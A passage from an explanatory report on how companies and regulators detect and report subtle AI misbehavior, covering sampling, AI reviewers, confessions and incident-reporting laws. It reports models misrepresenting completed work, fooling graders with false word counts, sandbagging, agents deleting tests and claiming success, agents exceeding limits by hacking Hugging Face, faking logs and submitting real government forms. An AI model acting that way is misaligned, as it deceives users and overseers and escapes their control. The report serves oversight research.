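| Experts read a random sample | Wrong content in the expert's field | Rare faults, and false claims about work if the log is missing | Borrowed from hospitals |
| Reviewers search for clues, then read | Failures that leave a trace, such as regret or a deleted file | Errors that the user believed and never mentioned again | Borrowed from hospitals; tried on AI |
| AI models review conversations in bulk | Deception and flattery, even when fairly rare | Errors that the reviewing model also believes | Tested on AI |
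| The company asks users later what happened | Bad advice that people followed | Harmless errors and lasting false beliefs | Borrowed from hospitals |
| The model discloses its own shortcuts | Shortcuts that the model can recognize | Mistakes that it can't | Tested on AI, in the laboratory |

### Reading a random sample

A company could pick 1,000 conversations about medicines at random and pay pharmacists to read them. If they found a wrong answer in 20, the error rate would be about 2%. Unlike a count of complaints, this figure shows how common errors are, and it includes errors that no user noticed.

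This method takes a lot of time when faults are rare. If a fault occurs in 1 conversation in 1,000, there is a 37% chance that a sample of 1,000 will contain no examples. To have a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once, the pharmacists would have to read about 3,000 conversations, which would take 750 hours at 15 minutes each.

Fifteen minutes may also be too little. Potts and Sudhof each read 100 ChatGPT conversations while preparing their study. Some users asked very hard analytical questions, wanted complex code debugged, or switched between languages. Potts and Sudhof concluded that reviewing one conversation thoroughly can require extensive research, and that people often can't do it without help from an AI.

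A company can save effort by sampling more heavily where it expects trouble. In the Claude data that Sharma and colleagues studied, about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential to disempower the user. The figure was about 5% for health and below 1% for software development, which made up roughly 40% of use. A company looking for flattery should therefore read more conversations about relationships, then weight the results by each subject's share of all use.

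A pharmacist can judge an answer about a drug from the chat alone, but checking for flattery requires the brother-in-law comparison, and checking an agent's summary requires the agent's log.

### Searching for clues

An AI company could adapt the hospitals' trigger tool and search its conversations for clues like these:

- An agent deleted a test file and then reported success.
- The chatbot dropped a correct answer as soon as the user objected.
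- A user returned to an old conversation and regretted following its advice.

This list is a proposal, but Potts and Sudhof did something similar when they had AI models tag conversations with 63 signals, 50 describing the chatbot's behavior and 13 describing the user's.

Only ten conversations in their sample were "mystery failures", in which something went wrong but no signal explained it. They take this to mean that their categories have relatively few blind spots. But the model that made the final judgment was given only the list of signals, so it had almost no way to recognize a failure that produced none.

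### What AI reviewers have found

AI models can read far more conversations than people can. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe an OpenAI study of about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They used GPT-5 Thinking to check replies for 20 kinds of misbehavior. These are some of the rates for GPT-5.4 in real use:

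| Kind of misbehavior | Per 100,000 replies | About one reply in |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 322 | 310 |
| Misrepresented what work it had completed | 259 | 390 |
| Concealed uncertainty | 247 | 410 |
| Lied about tools | 207 | 480 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 35 | 2,800 |
| Claimed to be working in the background | 8 | 12,000 |

In *calculator hacking*, the model uses its web browser to do a sum while behaving as if it had searched for information. The sum may well be right, so the user has no reason to complain. The behavior first appeared in GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues found in hindsight that an automated audit could have caught it before release.

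In one audit, researchers took conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a message from the user, and had a new, unreleased model write the next reply. AI reviewers then searched these replies for unfamiliar kinds of misbehavior and estimated how often each known kind would occur after release.

The forecasts were useful but uneven. The simulation predicted that GPT-5.4 would lie about tools 198 times per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 207, up from 65 with GPT-5.2. But it predicted only 1.7 cases of calculator hacking, and the actual figure was 35.2, about 21 times as many. Overall, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better than assuming that rates had not changed since GPT-5.2. In the 11 categories where the rate had changed by at least half, the forecasts beat that assumption in 8.

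Even a review this large can miss rare misbehavior. For GPT-5.4, the team searched roughly 700,000 replies from real use for new kinds of misbehavior. They calculated that they could reliably find any kind that occurred in at least one reply in 35,000, assuming their audit always recognized a kind that appeared ten times. They had little evidence for that assumption, because calculator hacking was the only new kind available to test it on. They also note that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of a million.

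One of the 20 categories covered emotional reliance, but none was sycophancy. AI reviewers can look for that too, though. When Sharma and colleagues had a model sort the ways Claude might distort users' beliefs, sycophantic agreement was the most common.

### When most alarms are false

A review of rare misbehavior will produce many false alarms even if the reviewer is very accurate. Suppose 1 conversation in 1,000 is deceptive. An AI detector has 95% *sensitivity*, meaning that it flags 95% of the deceptive conversations, and 99% *specificity*, meaning that it correctly passes 99% of the honest ones. This is what happens with 100,000 conversations:

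| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Honest | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,094 | 98,906 | 100,000 |

About 9% of the detector's alarms are correct (95 of 1,094). Honest conversations are so common that wrongly flagging 1% of them produces more alarms than catching nearly all of the deceptive ones.

The alarms are still worth having, because a person who reads the flagged conversations will find that about 1 in 12 is deceptive, compared with 1 in 1,000 in a random sample. But a company that automatically punished a model or alerted a customer after every alarm would usually be responding to a false alarm.

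A second detector could check the alarms. If it were equally accurate and its mistakes were independent of the first one's, it would keep about 90 of the 95 true alarms and ten of the 999 false ones, so about 90% of the remaining alarms would be right. If both detectors wrongly flagged the same honest conversations, the second would remove very few false alarms. Two models trained on similar data probably fall somewhere between these cases.

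False alarms also distort the count. The detector flagged 1.094% of conversations, about 11 times the true rate. If the company knows how accurate the detector is, it can correct for this:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

= (0.01094 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.001

A small error in the assumed specificity can greatly distort the corrected rate. If the detector's specificity were really 98.9% and the company still used 99%, the formula would give a rate of about 0.2%, twice the true rate. The same problem affects the ChatGPT figures. If the reviewer wrongly flagged one honest reply in 1,000 for misrepresenting its work, about 100 of the 259 cases would be false alarms. Williams and colleagues say that OpenAI had validated its graders but that the graders may be imperfect.

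People can measure false alarms by reading a few hundred flagged conversations. Measuring misses is much harder because the five deceptive conversations that the detector missed are among 98,906, so a reader would have to go through about 20,000 to find one. It takes less work for the company to plant errors in conversations and count how many the detector catches, though planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones.

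### Reviewers with the same blind spots

If the reviewing model also treats two hours as the right antacid interval, it will pass the wrong answer every time. A reviewer no stronger than the model it reviews may share many such errors, and a stronger one may still share some if both were trained on the same mistaken web page.

Potts and Sudhof could use reviewers much stronger than the old ChatGPT models, but they note that finding such reviewers is a challenge for anyone monitoring the newest models as people use them. The best available model has no stronger model to check it. OpenAI's study even used an older model, GPT-5 Thinking, to review GPT-5.4.

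A weaker model can partly make up for its lack of strength if it has more evidence. With the official drug leaflet, it can catch a wrong dosing interval, and with an agent's log, it can see that a test has disappeared. For categories of misbehavior that involve deception, OpenAI's reviewer could also read the reasoning that the model wrote before replying. This depends on the written reasoning staying honest and readable, and Williams and colleagues warn that it may not. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a UK AI Security Institute study (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026), found that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee.

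Flattery is harder to detect because there is no reference document for judging a restaurant plan. The reviewer may have learned to be agreeable from the same kind of training, and might find the praise reasonable. Comparing the replies to the owner and to the brother-in-law avoids this problem, because the reviewer only has to check whether the replies differ.

### Asking what happened afterward

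Some failures appear only after the conversation ends. In 0.018% of Claude conversations, Sharma and colleagues found signs that a user had acted against their own values, and in 0.048% they found signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief. They consider these figures likely lower bounds, because a person who regrets following Claude's advice may never return to say so.

To estimate how often advice goes wrong, a company could send its follow-up questions to a random sample of consenting users, because users who come back on their own probably have the strongest feelings.

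The answers also need a comparison group, since many restaurants fail even when their owners never consulted a chatbot. The company could randomly give some consenting users a more candid version of the chatbot and ask both groups months later whether they regretted a decision. Velez and colleagues used a comparison group this way in their study of covert persuasion. With coding agents, the company may not need to ask anybody, because it could check how often developers undo the agent's changes within a week.

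### Models that report on themselves

A coding agent that deletes a test has the information needed to report the deletion. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an attempt to train a model to make such reports.

After the model answers, the company asks it for a second output, called a *confession*. The confession lists the instructions the answer should have followed, whether it followed each one, and anything the model was unsure about. During training, the confession receives a separate reward based only on how honest and complete it is. Admitting to a shortcut earns that reward without reducing the reward for the main answer.

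In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote incorrect word counts, "(12)" and "(18)", after its sentences to fool the automated judge. In its confession, it admitted that it had not met the requirement.

*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains why a model that cheats on a task might still confess. Suppose a coding problem is so hard that an honest attempt has a 10% chance of passing, while a trick has a 50% chance of fooling the judge. The model then earns more reward by using the trick. Lying in the confession might also work 50% of the time, but an honest confession earns more because admitting to the trick is easy and the judge can easily confirm it once the model has pointed it out.

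OpenAI tested this by training a model with a weak judge that it could fool. The model got better at fooling the judge about its answers, but its confessions became more accurate, and it eventually admitted nearly all of its failures.

OpenAI reports a 4.4% average chance of a "false negative", in which the model disobeyed an instruction and didn't confess. This appears to be a share of all the test answers, including those where the model behaved well. If the model misbehaved in half of the answers, it didn't confess to about 9% of its misbehavior. If it misbehaved in a tenth of them, it didn't confess to 44%. The 9% figure may be closer because the tests were meant to provoke misbehavior, but the actual share can't be calculated from the 4.4% without knowing how often the model misbehaved.

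Most of the missing confessions occurred because the model didn't realize it had made a mistake. So confessions are much better at catching the deleted test than the antacid error, because a model that believes the two-hour interval is correct doesn't know it has anything to confess. Whether a model confesses to flattery depends on what it thinks the task was. If its list of instructions includes "give a frank opinion", it may admit to having been too kind, but if the list includes only "be encouraging", it will report success.

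Barak and colleagues recognize this limit, noting that a model may answer honestly about what people ask but stay silent on what nobody thought to ask. They also report that after a newer training run, the model was generally more likely to admit misbehavior but did worse on a test of *sandbagging*, or deliberately performing below its ability. Most of those cases were borderline, because the model admitted giving wrong answers but did not admit why.

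OpenAI trains the same model to answer and to confess, which could in theory make its answers worse. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids this by putting an honest persona in a separate add-on. The add-on is off while the model writes its normal answers, so training the add-on can't change them.

OpenAI describes confessions as a proof of concept. Even if they work in products, a company should check a sample of answers where the model reported no problem.

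### Estimating what everyone missed

A company can combine two incomplete searches to estimate how many cases both missed. Biologists do this with animals such as fish. They catch some, mark them, put them back and count how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Webster and Kemp (2012), in *Estimating Omissions from Searches*, trace the method to an 1896 Danish study of fish and note that it works for any search by two or more people.

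Suppose users report 60 real cases of an agent lying about its work. A separate audit of the same conversations finds 200, and 12 cases appear on both lists. The audit therefore found 12 of the 60 reported cases, or 20%. If it also found 20% of all cases, then 200 is a fifth of the total:

N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m = 60 × 200 / 12 = 1,000

n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of cases from each source, m is the number that appear in both, and N is the estimated total. The reporting channel captured 60 of about 1,000 cases, or 6%. Together, the two sources found 248 different cases, so both missed about 750.

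The estimate depends heavily on the overlap, which is often small. It would be 1,500 if eight cases had appeared on both lists instead of 12, and 750 if 16 had.

Mistakes in the lists usually make the estimate too high. *Linkage Free Dual System Estimation* (2019) explains that the two lists normally have to be matched perfectly for the estimate to be unbiased. If four of the 12 shared cases came from users who didn't attach their conversations, the company might not match them to the audit's findings, and would then estimate 1,500 cases instead of 1,000. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026), a paper on computer-checked mathematics, describes a related problem in ecology, where errors in genetic samples create "ghost" animals that can never be caught again and so inflate the estimated population. Mistaken complaints have the same effect. If 20 of the 60 reports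 were wrong, the correct estimate would be 40 × 200 / 12, or about 670.

For subtle misbehavior, though, the estimate is more likely to be too low. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) states that the simple formula assumes every case is equally likely to be found. In practice, both users and auditors can easily spot a clumsy lie but may miss a polished one.

Suppose another 4,000 lies are so polished that neither source ever finds one. The true total is then 5,000, and the channel captured only 1.2% of them, but the formula still gives 1,000 because its three inputs haven't changed. The estimate covers only the kinds of cases that at least one source could find. Even if both sources find a few of the polished lies, they will overlap mostly on the clumsy ones, which makes m too large and N too small.

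OpenAI's monitoring of its own coding agents shows how the formula could mislead. IT Brief UK reported in March 2026 that OpenAI had monitored tens of millions of internal coding sessions over five months. The company said its monitor had flagged every interaction that employees separately reported, as well as others. But if every report also appears in the audit, then m equals n₁ and the formula gives N = n₂, which implies that the monitor found every case. The monitor may still have missed cases that employees could not see either.

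The best defense is to use two sources that miss things for different reasons. User reports and an AI that reads the same chat may both miss a fluent lie, but a check of the agent's log doesn't depend on how convincing the summary sounds. Software engineers have used the capture-recapture method since at least Eick and colleagues, who treated the defects found by each inspector as a separate catch. According to *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization*, they applied it to 13 design reviews in which nobody knew the true number of defects, so they could not check their estimates. The method is borrowed from ecology and software inspection, and applying it to AI complaints is this report's proposal.

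### Planting errors to test the channel

If the company plants the errors itself, it knows exactly how many there are. The experiments on doctors and programmers used planted errors to measure what people notice. The same approach could measure what they report:

1. Volunteers agree to use a chatbot for a month, knowing that some answers will contain deliberate faults. They don't know which ones or how many.
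2. The researchers insert faults of each kind, such as a wrong fact, excessive praise or a false claim to have checked a source.
3. Volunteers use the normal reporting button, and nobody reminds them.
4. The reports go to the usual staff, who don't know about the test.
5. The researchers count how many faults led to a report that the staff understood. They then correct every fault and ask the volunteers which ones they noticed.

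If 200 volunteers each receive five faults and the staff recognize 30 of the 1,000 from reports, the capture rate is 3%. The interviews help show where the others were lost. If volunteers noticed 400 faults but reported only 35, the company should work on the reporting step. A better report button would hardly help if they noticed only 40 and reported 35 of them.

The volunteers know to expect faults and will probably be more alert than ordinary users, so the result is best read as an upper limit. The researchers also need to count reports about unaltered answers, because some volunteers will report anything unusual.

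Ethics limits which faults researchers can plant. They should not give a wrong dosing interval to somebody who might take the drug, even with signed consent, or praise a real restaurant plan while its owner is deciding whether to quit a job. Safer tests would use fictional patients, invented business plans or code that never leaves a practice project, and researchers would correct the fault as soon as the task ends. People in crisis should not take part, and volunteers should be able to leave at any time. A company shouldn't plant faults in ordinary customers' conversations without their consent, however useful the data would be.

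These limits make the test less realistic where the stakes are highest. People may check a fictional prescription less carefully than their own, or more carefully because they know they are in a study. Researchers can test the last step of the chain without risk to users by sending the company's staff invented reports about known faults and counting how many they recognize.

### Privacy, and who else could do the work

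Users may be unhappy that a company reads conversations they never reported. Sharma and colleagues used an Anthropic tool called Clio to reduce this problem. AI models rated the conversations, grouped similar ones and summarized each group, so the researchers could study patterns without reading individual chats. The summaries contained illustrative phrases but no word-for-word quotations.

Williams and colleagues removed identifying information automatically and published only totals and comparisons. They used conversations only from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and left out temporary chats, business accounts and any conversation with an attached file. These protections are reasonable, but they exclude conversations from a hospital's business account, for example, or from a patient who uploaded a photo of a prescription. The study also excluded OpenAI's coding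 agent from these rates, so its figure of 259 cases of misrepresented work per 100,000 replies is weak evidence about agents that delete tests.

Exclusions also affect the two-source estimate. If users report problems from business accounts but the audit doesn't cover those accounts, those cases can never appear on both lists, and the estimated total will be too high. The company should compare the two lists only for conversations that could have appeared on both.

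Summaries are enough for counting, but a pharmacist has to see the actual answer to confirm an error. One compromise is to recruit users who agree to let experts read their conversations, as the WildChat users agreed to publication. These users may avoid discussing their illnesses and quarrels.

Outsiders can do some of this work with public data. Williams and colleagues had three GPT-5 models write new replies to 100,000 WildChat conversations and compared the rates of misbehavior with those in real use. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 when the researchers started from recent ChatGPT conversations. The WildChat estimates correctly predicted which of two models would behave better about 64% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Outsiders usually can't see a model's written reasoning. Hiding it from the reviewer increased the average error for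 misbehavior involving deception from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though the difference was not statistically significant.

A university or consumer group could use the public WildChat dataset to roughly compare several companies' models without anyone's permission. The comparison would be weakest for coding agents because the dataset contains only chats. A pharmacists' association could better compare how chatbots handle drug questions by asking every major one the same 500 each month, although its questions may not resemble what patients ask.

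Sidhu and colleagues note that regulations and standards usually make developers and deployers responsible for monitoring, but effective monitoring also needs users, outside auditors, researchers and central incident bodies. For example, an independent auditor could run its own detector inside a company's systems and take only the counts. This would protect privacy better than handing over the conversations, and the company would no longer decide what qualifies as misbehavior.

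OpenAI took a smaller step in this direction by publicly registering its study's forecasts for GPT-5.4. The team revised them after the release but before looking at the results. It also corrected a registered figure for fabricated facts that had made the method look better than it was. Outsiders can compare the forecasts with the results, but both depend on OpenAI's own graders and on conversations only OpenAI can read.

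## Would disclosure rules for frontier developers bring subtle misbehavior to light?

OpenAI chose to count its models' misbehavior and publish the totals. A law could require the same of every *frontier developer*, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models. Existing laws require companies to report only disasters and a few near-disasters, which leaves out nearly all wrong doses, flattering replies and false summaries of work.

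### Who must report what, and how fast

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", in practice the most powerful ones, to track "serious incidents" and report them to the EU's AI Office without undue delay (Fischer and Presta, 2026, *AI Goes Off Script*). An incident is serious if it leads to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. As published in July 2025, the EU's code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, gives signatories two days to make a first report of disrupted infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for the other harms.

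The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must report "critical safety incidents", of which there are four kinds:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
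- A "catastrophic risk" comes true and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer, under conditions described below.

A *catastrophic risk* is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

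New York's RAISE Act uses essentially the same definition of an incident, according to Fischer and Presta. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, as reported in the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that New York's 72-hour reporting deadline uses a "reasonable belief" standard, so a company can't wait until it is certain before reporting.

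| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Yes; fines possible since August 2026 | Yes, since 2026 | From January 1, 2027 |
| Deadline | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours |
| Recipient | AI Office | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour cases, a suitable authority such as the police | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
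| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* is the source for the New York fines, and The Next Web reported the EU fines in August 2026. California can fine only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, although smaller frontier developers also have to report.

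Illinois has joined them with a law signed on July 6. Dunne (2026) reports that the law uses shared definitions and requires regular audits of safety practices by an independent third party, which no other US state does. It takes effect at the beginning of 2027 and also sets a 72-hour deadline.

California's rules may soon change. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wanted a tougher version of a law it had once opposed. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom signed a law on certifying independent organizations to review AI models for safety risks (State of California, *Executive Order N-9-26*, 2026). On November 18, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced next steps toward mandatory safety standards. *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed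 up new AI safety rules* (Wolffe, 2026) reports that Newsom was planning another order so that agencies could prepare for new rules sooner. But on November 30, Fischer and Presta still described the definition of a critical safety incident as narrow.

### When a model deceives its developer

The fourth kind of incident in SB 53 is the only one that doesn't require anyone to have suffered harm. It is in effect a near-miss rule for deception, but a case has to meet every one of these conditions:

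1. The model uses deceptive techniques against the company that developed it.
2. It does so to subvert that company's controls or monitoring.
3. This happens outside an evaluation designed to provoke such behavior.
4. The manner of the deception demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

Suppose a coding agent deletes a customer's failing test and reports that all tests pass. The case fails the first condition because the agent deceived the customer, not its developer. If the agent did the same to one of its developer's own engineers, the case would meet the first condition, and perhaps the second if the test counts as a control. It would still fail the fourth, because a missing test in an ordinary program does not make a catastrophe more likely.

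The third condition protects safety research. Companies design tests to elicit lies from their models, and a company that had to report every lie it elicited might run fewer tests. But the fourth condition leaves a lot to the judgment of the developer, who makes the first report on a case and has to decide whether a lie increased the risk of a disaster that has never happened.

### Four cases under three laws

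The next table applies the definitions to four invented cases. These are readings of the laws, not official rulings.

| Case | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot praises a patient's decision to stop taking medication | Only if it leads to death or serious harm | No, even if the patient dies | No, as in California |
| A chatbot gives a dangerous dose, and a pharmacist catches it | No | No | No |
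| An agent deletes a test and tells the customer that all tests pass | Only if it leads to one of the listed harms | No | No |
| A model hides its actions from its developer's monitoring | Only if it leads to one of the listed harms | Yes, if it meets all four conditions; 15 days | Yes, on the same conditions; 72 hours |

Of the three laws, only the EU's could cover the patient's death, but someone would still have to connect the death with the conversation. California's law covers weapons, crimes and loss of control, which do not include a chatbot agreeing too readily with a patient.

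The pharmacist's case is a classic near miss, and no developer would have to report it under any of the three laws.

### A break-in below the threshold

A much more dramatic incident has already tested these laws. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents in an internal cybersecurity test had exploited a software flaw, reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, an investigation by the nonprofit METR found that about 1,200 agents discovered a hidden message board and about 700 joined the attack. Some faked parts of their activity logs.

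At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Three of the four definitions clearly don't fit, because nobody died or was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion. The deception clause is more debatable. Faking a log looks like a deceptive technique against the developer's monitoring. The clause exempts only evaluations designed to provoke deception, and this one tested hacking. California could have argued that agents able to do this had shown a greater risk of catastrophe, but it evidently didn't read the clause that way. Its spokesperson told Mission Local that the law was never meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

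Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the hearing, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. If few events are reportable, the state can't tell from a lack of reports whether companies are safe, careless or withholding reports.

Fischer and Presta write that OpenAI reported the break-in to the EU's AI Office, which found the disclosure insufficient and began to investigate. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4 that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, possibly that month.

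Yet it is unclear whether OpenAI had to report the break-in. On a strict reading, it caused none of the harms in the Act's definition of a serious incident. The Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance isn't binding. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, OpenAI did not report another incident, in May 2026, involving RubyGems, a code-sharing service. OpenAI has not said whether it told the AI Office about a June breach of an Australian government health portal. The institute thinks legal uncertainty may be part of the reason, and favors interpreting the reporting duty according to its purpose.

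A law that doesn't clearly cover hundreds of agents breaking into another company won't cover an agent deleting a test. This may be deliberate, since a law about catastrophes has good reason to leave subtle misbehavior such as flattery to someone else, but no one else is currently responsible for it.

### What the public can report

California's Office of Emergency Services must provide a way for members of the public to report critical safety incidents, and IRMI, a publisher on insurance and risk, quotes almost identical wording from New York's law. Both states ask for the date, a short plain description, the reasons the event qualifies as such an incident, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model.

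An ordinary user could provide the first two. The third requires reading the statute, and few outsiders could answer the fourth. Under SB 53, the state "shall" review reports from developers but only "may" review those from the public. A patient given the wrong antacid interval could report it, but the event wouldn't qualify and the state wouldn't have to review the report.

SB 53 also requires developers to publish, with each new model, a way for people to contact them. This provision comes closest to covering ordinary complaints, but the law doesn't require the company to answer them or count them. The whistleblower protections are also narrow. They apply to employees who handle the risk of critical safety incidents, and they cover reports of catastrophic dangers and violations of the act. They would have given little protection to an OpenAI tester who felt that GPT-4o was "slightly off".

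China went further on everyday complaints. Its 2023 interim rules on generative AI require providers to set up convenient complaint channels, publish how they handle complaints and how long this takes, and tell people the result. Telling people the result would give them the feedback that hospital staff often lack, but people can't report an error they never noticed.

### Seven recommendations from GovAI

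GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief by Zaheed Kara published on September 18, 2026, starts by noting that the public learned about that year's break-ins from independent researchers, the AI companies, companies that agents had breached and government evaluators. The news did not come from mandatory reports, although several jurisdictions required them. Kara also objects that the EU doesn't require an independent investigation or make developers routinely share the lessons from incidents.

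The brief makes seven recommendations. The middle column considers what each might do about the coding agent that deletes a test.

| Recommendation | Possible effect on the deleted test | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Require reports of near misses | Covers it before harm occurs, if the law counts it as serious enough | Borrowed from other industries |
| Include training, evaluation and internal use | Covers agents that mislead the developer's own engineers | Proposed |
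| Require independent investigations of serious incidents and near misses | Little, because one deleted test is rarely serious | Borrowed from aviation |
| Make it easier to attribute actions to an agent | Helps establish who or what deleted it | Proposed |
| Specify which data developers must preserve | Keeps the log that shows the deletion | Proposed |
| Pilot safe harbors for candid, early reports | Makes a company readier to report what it finds | Borrowed from aviation |
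| Require plans to fix failures, check on them and share the lessons | Lets other companies look for the same fault | Borrowed from aviation |

The recommendation on data may be the most useful for subtle misbehavior. However good the reporting rules are, nobody can use a deleted log in a report, audit or investigation. But the Hugging Face agents faked some of their logs, so the developer also has to record the data somewhere the agent can't alter it.

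A *safe harbor* protects a company from some legal consequences if it reports in good faith, much as the FAA protects pilots who report their own mistakes. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* also proposes one, along with a financial incentive for a voluntary system. Developers would pay a deposit before joining and get it back in stages as long as they took part in good faith. Nobody has shown that either idea would work with AI companies.

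### Citizens, open models and agents

The recommendations from GovAI mostly concern what developers know. In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, Dixon and Frase (2024) start from a different problem, which is that the US has no concerted effort to collect incidents. They propose a hybrid system with mandatory reports for specified incidents, voluntary reports from people involved in other incidents, and "citizen" reports from the public, journalists and watchdogs. The pharmacist who caught the dose could file a voluntary report, and a patient who found the right interval in the leaflet could file a citizen report.

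Each route makes up for a weakness in the others. A company might stay silent about an incident that a customer would report, while a customer can't see the internal test in which the same fault first appeared. But all three routes depend on somebody noticing the problem.

Matias and Zhang wrote their memo in response to New York's law, which selects models by the money and computing power used to train them. They argue that these are the wrong criteria, and would instead judge risk by how independently a system acts, where people use it and which tools it controls. A small model with access to a company's bank account could then be judged riskier than a large one that only chats. They cite a June 2026 demonstration by University of Toronto researchers that AI models anyone can download and run could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads.

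When a customer runs a downloaded model on its own machines, the model's developer never sees the conversation or the log, so a duty on the developer can't produce a report. Matias and Zhang therefore want reporting to span the whole chain of companies that supply and deploy a system. For the deleted test, that would include the software firm that packaged the agent and the customer's own IT department.

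They also warn that reinforcement learning gives models an incentive to mislead testers and incident investigators, and that scientists have no reliable way to minimize this. An investigator who asks the agent why the test disappeared might get another false summary.

### The US federal process

The United States has no general law that requires developers to disclose dangerous model behavior. Merken and Scarcella (2026) explain in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* that other laws cover some cases. Public companies have four business days to disclose a cybersecurity incident once they judge it material to investors, and every state requires notice when certain personal data leaks. If a company finds alarming behavior in a test and none of these laws applies, it may have no clear duty to tell anyone. A bill in Congress would require reports of behavior such as attempts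 to evade human oversight.

*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes how the administration began to set up incident reporting in October 2026. The White House's Super Intelligence Force said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. At its first formal meeting, it put Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon, in charge of designing a reporting process. The next day, three federal agencies, including the standards institute NIST, published voluntary practices for incidents during the training and evaluation of advanced agents.

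This guidance defines a *control incident* as an event in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take, and these compromise the measures its operator uses to limit the task or preserve human oversight. An event can qualify even if it affects nobody outside the company, but not if an outsider's attack, such as instructions hidden in a web page, was the primary cause. A *control near miss* is an event that fell short of an incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

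This definition comes closest, of those in use, to covering the deleted test. Nobody told the agent to delete it, and the false summary keeps a person from supervising the work. Whether one test is "significant" is debatable, and a customer's project is neither training nor evaluation. But a developer that saw its agent do this during training could report it under the guidance as a near miss, if not an incident.

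The guidance has nothing comparable for incorrect content or flattery. A chatbot that praises a restaurant plan has not bypassed any control, and it is doing roughly what its training rewarded.

The practices call for companies to keep tamper-resistant logs, reconstruct what the agents did, find the root cause and strengthen controls before the system resumes work. They are voluntary, but they could gain some legal force in California. SB 53 lets the state accept compliance with a federal guidance document in place of its own reporting rule if the federal standard is at least as strict and the company declares that it will follow that standard.

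### What developers disclose without a clear duty

Companies already disclose a fair amount. In October 2026 Anthropic reported several actions its models had taken unprompted during testing, two of which Hoefer describes. In one, a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice page failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them and said nobody had compromised its systems.

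In the other case, a model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. This is a good example of subtle misbehavior because police departments receive many tips, and a false one from an AI can look like any other. According to Hoefer, Anthropic discovered the problem more than two months after the model sent the tip.

Other disclosures were slower or more grudging. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that an agent had breached its Medicare statistics portal, and then did so by emailing a general public inbox. OpenAI apologized and said it should have shared its early findings before finishing its investigation. Google's Gemini broke into three companies during an outside lab's test, and Google told the public nearly two months later, when the Wall Street Journal asked about it.

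Voluntary disclosure also lets the company decide what outsiders may examine. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research investigate the Hugging Face break-in, but limited them to activity from June 26 to July 13, although it had detected irregular behavior in May. Mission Local reports that the investigators agreed not to assess the company's safeguards or its response.

Companies also share some information privately. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes an agreement among several large developers to exchange information on vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The agreement covers national security and public safety, but it is unclear how the companies use it.

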